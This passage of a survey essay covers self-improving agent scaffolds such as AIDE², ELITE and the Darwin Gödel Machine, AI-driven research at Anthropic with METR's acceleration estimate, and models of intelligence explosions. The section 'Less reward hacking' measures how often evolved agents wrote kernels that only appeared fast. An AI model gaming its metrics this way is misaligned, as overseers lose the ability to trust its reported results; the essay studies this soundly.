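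*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that reads its own code in the computer's memory and replaces parts of it while running, including the part that decides what to change next. The agent can check its score on practice problems, but the model, rather than a fixed rule, decides which changes to keep. Using GPT-3.5, the agent scored 64.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 53.4% for a system in which a fixed program designs the agents. Its lead on three other benchmarks was at most 1.5 points.

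The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with coding tests and an archive of every version that can still edit code. It keeps mediocre versions because they may lead to better ones later. It favours parents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

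Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that the November papers on weight editing lacked, in which the original agent made every edit. The results were worse than when edited agents made the edits, which is good evidence that a better scaffold can make a better editor. However, the original agent was easy to improve on because it was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agents also couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

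### How AIDE² works

Coding skill is only a rough guide to research skill. In September 2026 Weco AI published AIDE², which applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

In the inner loop, the research agent receives working code and a number to improve, such as a model's accuracy. It writes a new version, runs it, sees the score and tries again until it has used up a fixed dollar budget for model calls and running its code. It then submits one version, which the software scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these scores across all tasks. The tasks involve training models, solving hard puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

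In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, it becomes the version to edit next. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because grading a rewrite costs much more than proposing one.

Grading on private data prevents a research agent from earning a high grade by overfitting to the score it can see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current version on the visible score, so the private data did affect which rewrites the loop kept. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

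### Eight days and seven accepted rewrites

The main run produced 99 proposed rewrites in eight days. The loop accepted seven, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The final grade is probably somewhat too high, because the loop keeps the best of many noisy results. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. In this table, each number after ± is one standard error.

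| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
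| WeatherBench 2 (weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four. The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the selection tasks resembled improving a physics-based forecasting model.

The agent the loop produced clearly beats the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. The two are level on FML-Bench, the gap on MLE-Bench is about as large as its margin of error, and WeatherBench 2 is a single task that each agent tried three times. Even the ALE-Bench result is weak evidence that the loop improves on human engineering, because the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent the loop started with. Most of the gains came in the first half of the run. The loop accepted two more rewrites between steps 47 and 85, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose.

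A good engineer might make many of the same changes. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into nearly every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also works from a short summary of its history, which makes its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a fixed budget.

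Other changes did nothing. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but it never changed the agent's choice in a held-out run. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. The fix was legitimate, but it probably raised the grade on that task without making the agent better at research.

### Less reward hacking

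A loop that selects for high scores might produce agents that cheat more. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on a kind of task the loop had never used, writing faster low-level code for graphics chips. The agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers then used the code in training a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code had looked at least slightly faster in isolation but then crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in training.

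The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over the human-built one is a difference of three cases. The fall from 55% is more convincing, but nobody knows which rewrite caused it. One possible cause is a reminder, added to the agent's prompts, that hidden data will decide the model's score.

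### The agent that did the rewriting

In the main run, Weco's human-built agent made all 99 proposals. The run improved the agent being edited but did not change the agent doing the editing, so it does not meet the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. To meet it, a discovered agent would have to take over the editing, and progress would speed up only if that agent edited better than Weco's.

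Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop six more times, for 50 steps each, always starting with the agent from step 47 as the one to improve. That same agent did the editing in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

The discovered agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one. This could mean that it edits more efficiently, but the three runs of each agent varied too much to show a difference, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much.

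The test shows that a discovered agent can do the editing without obvious loss of quality, but it shows no sign of the acceleration that an intelligence explosion requires. The Darwin Gödel Machine found an advantage for editors that had themselves been edited, but it compared them with a bare agent, while AIDE² had to beat a mature product. One possible explanation is that scaffold changes improve editing a great deal at first and then very little. Another is that Opus 4.7 supplied most of the skill in both sets of runs, so the scaffold hardly mattered.

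### Scaffolds that overfit

An evolving scaffold can become too well suited to the tasks used to select it. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *RRSI*, a project led from Google Cloud. They used regularisation, the machine learning term for limits that stop a system from fitting its training examples too closely.

Their loop limits both the proposals and what it accepts. A proposal may combine several edits early in the run but fewer later on, so that the loop can tell which edit helped. A separate critic throws out edits that mention particular tasks or answers. The loop also measures how much the score varies when nothing changes, and rejects any version that falls below the best score so far by more than that amount. If a version's gain is larger than the noise, its extra cost must satisfy:

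increase in tokens used ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score

For example, if β₀ were 5% and β₁ were 10% per point, a version that gained two points could use up to 25% more tokens.

The researchers evolved scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of legal tasks, then tested them on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. Without the limits, the legal score rose from 89.4 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. With the limits, the legal score rose to 90.5 and the average on the other benchmarks to 43.6. Selecting on the legal score alone would therefore have picked the scaffold that did worse on the other benchmarks. The scaffold evolved with the limits used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 3.80 million for the one evolved without them and 1.56 million for the original, so some of the gain came from doing more work on each task.

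### Leaving out the task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that goes further by removing task scores altogether. In each generation, the agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then compares the seven programs, decides which features would work together, and writes those into a single new version. Automatic checks make sure this version runs, but nobody tests how well it solves problems until the process has ended.

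With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the starting agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. From the same start, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3%. Both of these systems had used those 60 tasks to guide their evolution, so their scores partly reflect optimization on the test tasks. On two other benchmarks where the starting agent scored 64.0%, ELITE reached 73.3% and 69.3%, while the other two systems changed the score by no more than 1.3 points. ELITE took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a separate test with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting scaffold, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

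These results weaken the claim that a self-editing system needs a grader for every change. A model can apparently judge a good deal about a program by reading it. But ELITE still relied on a simpler outside check, which tested whether each version runs. When Ren and colleagues removed this check, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the unedited agent's 62.7%. Without task scores, the agent also can't detect when it has got worse. In one run examined afterwards, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and the score fell twice along the way.

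ELITE's savings matter because testing usually uses the most tokens. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave several self-improving agents a series of programming tasks and counted every token. For three of the more elaborate methods, including that of Xia and colleagues, checking the changes took 75% to 94% of the tokens spent on improvement. A much simpler agent, which only kept a short note of lessons from its failures, matched or beat all three in accuracy and used about two thirds fewer tokens. The setup put the elaborate methods at a disadvantage, because they had to judge each change on two to four recent tasks and had at most 89 tasks, and often only 15, in which to recoup the tokens spent on improvement. A company that deploys the same agent millions of times could justify much more testing.

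### A ceiling for a fixed model

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that if an agent rewrites its scaffold (the code around its model) but the model stays fixed, its progress will eventually level off, though it won't necessarily be slow or steady before then. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

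The mathematics is simple. Suppose that each round t of revision raises quality by an amount gₜ, and that quality can't exceed a ceiling B. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − starting quality

If an agent starts at 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, it can gain at most 0.5 in total. That allows at most 50 gains of 0.01, so later gains have to shrink towards zero. Gains of a fixed size could continue only if the ceiling kept rising.

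Applying this to a fixed model requires two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can let the model find solutions it could not find before. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it could not have checked before. The second is that each set of weights has some maximum that no scaffold can exceed. Progress must then stop at or below that maximum, but the agent may improve quickly for a while as its tools get better. Running more copies of the model and picking the best answer doesn't raise the maximum, but it may get the system there sooner.

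Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues don't prove either assumption. A maximum plausibly exists for a model that only writes and runs ordinary code, but their argument doesn't show how high it is, and it could be far above what today's scaffolds achieve. On some tasks, a better scaffold can evidently make up for a large difference between models. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE²'s final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold, though some of the starting scaffold's runs ended early because their prompts had grown too long.

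Xia and colleagues evolved a scaffold with Gemini 3.5 Flash that raised that model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same scaffold raised the score of a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, only from 11.2% to 14.6%. This fits the idea that the model limits how much a scaffold can help, although a scaffold designed for the weaker model might have helped it more.

The ceiling also disappears if the agent can train models. Zhang and colleagues noted that agents like theirs could in principle rewrite training code and produce a new model, but they left this out because of the cost. An agent that did this and then ran on the new model would no longer have fixed weights, and it would have moved from editing its scaffold to automated research.

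### The experiment that would test it

Existing data are not enough to tell whether changing the scaffold raises the limit of what a fixed model can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues let two Claude models revise their solutions to 55 programming problems over four rounds. For the stronger model, the average gain per round shrank from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But as more problems were solved, fewer and harder ones remained, which would shrink the gains whether or not such a limit exists. The researchers also found that the amount of code changed fell over the course of real programming sessions, including sessions from before AI tools existed.

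They propose an experiment, which they have not run, that keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold. The agent would work on the same problems with four scaffolds:

- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to run tests and search the code;
- all of these, plus the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The agent would complete every round even after solving a problem, so that the set of problems stayed the same. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage separates new ability from speed. If an agent without tools solves 60 of 100 problems in 50 attempts at each, and an agent with tests solves the same 60 in five, the tests have only saved time. If the second agent solves 75, the tests have also enabled it to solve new problems.

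The hypothesis predicts that coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher point when a new tool extends what the agent can do. The plateau could rise during a run only for the agent that writes its own tools. If coverage were the same with all four scaffolds, the hypothesis would be wrong. A rising plateau would not show whether the agent was getting better at making tools. Testing that would require a comparison of editors, as in the ignition test.

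### What each loop contributes

Scaffold rewriting resembles in-place self-modification in what it changes and how quickly. The agent rewrites its own working code, and the new version can start immediately, without a training run. Gödel Agent is the clearest example because it changes its code while running.

Agents that rewrite the code around a fixed model take most of their method from research automation. They need ideas, trial runs and a way to compare them, and the trials usually take more resources than the ideas. The results can also be reused elsewhere, as research results can. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which develops the Darwin Gödel Machine further, reports that its evolved scaffolds still help when a different model runs inside them. The editor can also be separate from the agent it edits. In AIDE²'s main run, the two had different scaffolds and different models, which makes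 the run closer to automated research than to self-modification.

People also still fix some part of each loop, such as the tasks, the budget or the rule for accepting a change. Sometimes this is deliberate. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lets a model rewrite several layers of its scaffold but freezes the code of the top-level rewriter to prevent unrestricted changes to the rewriting process. Even if the agent could change all these parts, it would still depend on a model that can only be improved by changing its weights. At present, AI companies make nearly all such changes by training new models.

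## AI systems doing research at AI companies

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and run many of its experiments, while people still choose most of what to study. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. But Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence behind that estimate, so outsiders can't fully verify it.

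### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into the shared code it runs in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

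The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after output per engineer had stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold estimate mentioned earlier comes from a March poll in which 130 research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer.

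Claude also needs less instruction than it used to. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, partly by whether the user had to correct anything, so a session with an error that nobody noticed could count as a success.

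In April, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had carried out a whole research project. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between them each method closed:

share of gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

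For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that scores 70% closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment, but they had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents always had a clear score to raise. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-size production models, which is a common problem with small experiments.

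Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second goal is much more demanding, because an intern mostly works on problems that someone else has chosen.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for its research. The analysis appeared on METR's website, though some of Kwa's colleagues there disagree with it.

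A researcher who works 40 hours a week might finish one project in that time, with 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI made the coding instant, the researcher could finish two projects a week, which would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means people are also writing more code for each project, and the extra code is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

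Kwa represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another:

researcher's output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If code rises from 1 to 8 and other work stays at 1, output rises to the square root of 8, or 2.83.

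Research also needs experiment compute. To allow for this, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

By this calculation, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.83 times as productive, which makes research go 1.77 times as fast if compute stays fixed.

The answer falls further if some of the code adds nothing. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as METR's example of a tool that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on one another. The last row of this table assumes that about a third of the remaining code is worthless.

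| Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 4.4 | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.35 |

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but changing this assumption has little effect on the estimated rise in output. If the two were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would shift time from coding to other work, so they would have to code more than 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. Their output would rise 2.75-fold. If the elasticity were 2, they would spend more time coding, a 4.8-fold speedup would be enough to produce the same amount of code, and their output would rise 2.91-fold. A higher elasticity lowers the speedup needed but raises the output gained from a given speedup. These effects nearly cancel because the observed increase in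 code happens to be close to 7.4-fold, the value at which they balance.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than code where mistakes are costly. When Kwa allows for that, the estimate of researchers' output falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. But all these figures assume that AI does not help with the rest of the job. If it made that part 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, and research would go about 1.9 times as fast.

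Kwa estimates that AI multiplies researchers' output by about 2.5. This assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write more code than is useful because writing it with AI is fun. They can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. These programmers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, but the result is a good reason to treat the company's staff poll with caution.

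### METR's estimate of the speedup

Another measure of AI's effect is how fast the finished models improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

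METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

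Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models also get close to full marks on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

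METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, this most simply means that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

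Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but they don't let anyone else check it. Outsiders have enough information to dispute the index scores, but much less for judging the 80%.

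### How much of the speedup is due to AI

Anthropic's progress may have accelerated because of reasoning training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to work through a chain of thought. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning training, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress shows a similar doubling, but only from late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning training caused both accelerations, with the effect coming later at Anthropic.

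This fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of the present, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Newer, unreleased models make that objection hard to maintain, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, they aren't evidence against the view of nostalgebraist, who also expects the faster pace to last.

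The other alternative explanation is more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Using the same formula from Greenblatt, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

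If both researchers' output and experiment compute triple, the pace of research triples. If only researchers' output triples, the pace rises by a factor of 1.83, which is less than half as large an increase. But Tadepalli infers the growth in compute partly from what Anthropic had reason to do. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given it more experiments to run, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too.

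Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, progress in algorithms must triple to three units a year to double the total to four. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to that progress, and compute does not increase, progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity. Researchers must therefore become nine times as productive to triple it.

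Cotra allows for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, which gives a range of about 4 to 9. Since faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra raises the estimate for today to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two figures are close, but this doesn't prove much, since the staff are again judging their own productivity and Cotra's calculation is very uncertain.

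The result is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, even allowing for better models since July. Part of the difference comes from assuming that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. In the example above, if compute had also tripled relative to its old trend, tripling researchers' productivity would be enough to triple progress in algorithms. Knowing how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew would therefore resolve much of this disagreement.

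It would also help to show whether a shortage of chips limits automated research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting such a limit, which rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. For example, under the more pessimistic formula given earlier, extra labour could never quite double output. But if much of the speedup came from extra compute for experiments, it is only weak evidence of what labour can do without that compute. Davidson also points out that compute could still become a bottleneck later, as AI labour grows.

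### Where the models fall short

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

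The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

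The failure to design useful evaluations matters especially because an automated laboratory would need to invent its own tests as its models improved. This weakness may be hard to fix through training, because judgement cannot be graded automatically the way mathematics and code can, and the results of choosing a research direction may take months to appear.

Anthropic's evidence about research judgement is weaker than its headline result suggests. Mythos Preview's 64% score against human researchers came from 129 cases that Anthropic had picked because the researcher had taken a detour. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The first test was meant to measure improvement from one model to the next, and it does show that improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement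 than Anthropic's researchers.

People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach has failed. They also review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it. Claude now reviews every proposed change too. In a test on past changes, its review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Staff also have far more ideas and half-built tools than they can pursue, so choosing between projects has become a larger part of their job now that code is quicker to write.

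METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But the researchers it interviewed described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon.

### No model is changing itself

All of this is research automation. Claude writes training code, runs experiments and repairs failed jobs, but the weights of each new model come from a training run. None of the figures from Anthropic or METR involves a model editing its own weights. Claude's work on Claude Code, the borderline case described earlier, comes closest to self-modification, but Anthropic's 80% figure covers its whole codebase and does not show how much of the code belongs to Claude Code.

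The evidence that each new system is a better helper than the last is stronger here than in the weight-editing experiments. Code merged per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter, as staff moved to newer models. Newer models also did far better when the company tested how much they could speed up the same small training program. But people directed the work on each of these models, so the improvement can't be credited to AI alone. New models that help with the next round of research already fit the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, but not yet the stricter usage that AISI describes, in which the whole process runs without people.

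## How fast each loop can turn

The speed of an improvement loop depends on the gain from each turn and on how long a turn takes, called the generation time. In-place self-modification has the shorter generation time, because an agent can edit its weights or scaffold in hours, while a new model takes months. But its gains so far have been small and have soon run out.

Suppose a system's research ability doubles every four months. It is eight times as good after one year and 64 times as good after two, which is exponential growth. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting at four months:

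4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 months

All the doublings fit within eight months, however many there are. On a graph, ability rises towards a vertical line at month eight, called a vertical asymptote.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process, which the philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026). AI systems working as researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. The example assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the last. If the work also doubled each time, every doubling would still take two years.

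### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this contest between effort and difficulty as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort until what Bostrom called the crossover, when the system begins to supply most of it. From then on, effort grows with the system's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growth in effort, and ability grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

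One system can have a different recalcitrance for each way of improving it. A crude scaffold is easy to improve at first and may soon become very hard to improve, while the model inside it still has plenty of room for better training. Nobody can observe the ratio's two parts, effort and recalcitrance, separately, so slow progress could mean too little effort or too hard a problem. The ratio also leaves out waiting time, as if every improvement started helping as soon as someone found it. That is roughly true of a scaffold edit but not of a change that requires a training run.

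### The returns parameter

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a quantity that is easier to measure. Their returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so the pace of progress depends on whether the next doubling needs more or less than twice as much research.

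The table starts with a doubling that takes four months and assumes that no effort goes to waste when more AI workers join in.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 |
| No limit | The same | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The eight-month example is the extreme case in the last row. An r of 2 would still mean very high returns, but the whole series would take nearly 14 months.

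To estimate r from past progress, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The result is very sensitive to the first figure. Another estimate they list, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency for all the software that goes into a model, would make r about 2.1. An estimate of 1.5-fold, for training small models, would make r less than 0.4. The figure for effort is also uncertain, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI workers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill conclude that the work so far has relied on flawed data and models, which they blame for much of the disagreement among experts.

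A single r also treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own returns, and the lower of the two decides whether progress keeps accelerating:

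r = min(efficiency returns, capability returns)

If AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research, doubling the number of AI workers eventually stops helping, because people still have to do the other 10%. If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much compute to run, the same chips are spread over more tasks and each task gets less AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency would therefore reduce the model's uncertainty more than better data on any other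 part of it.

Even if 1.07 is right, the acceleration would be gentle. By the table's arithmetic, each doubling would be about 4% shorter than the last, and a series of doublings that started at four months would take about seven and a half years in total instead of eight months.

The two loops may also differ in which kind of return they produce. Many successful scaffold edits, such as shorter prompts, mainly let the same model do more for the same money. A new model can also do tasks that the old one couldn't. If scaffold edits add little capability, then by Tadepalli's account a loop that relied on them alone would stall, however quickly it turned.

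### If experiments can't keep up

Cunningham and colleagues count experiment compute as part of research effort, but r alone doesn't show what happens if AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips for experiments. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI workers and explicitly sets aside shortages of chips for experiments or training. Whitfill and Wu worked out how such a shortage changes the condition for explosive growth:

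- If labour is a good substitute for experiment compute (an elasticity above 1), r must exceed 1.
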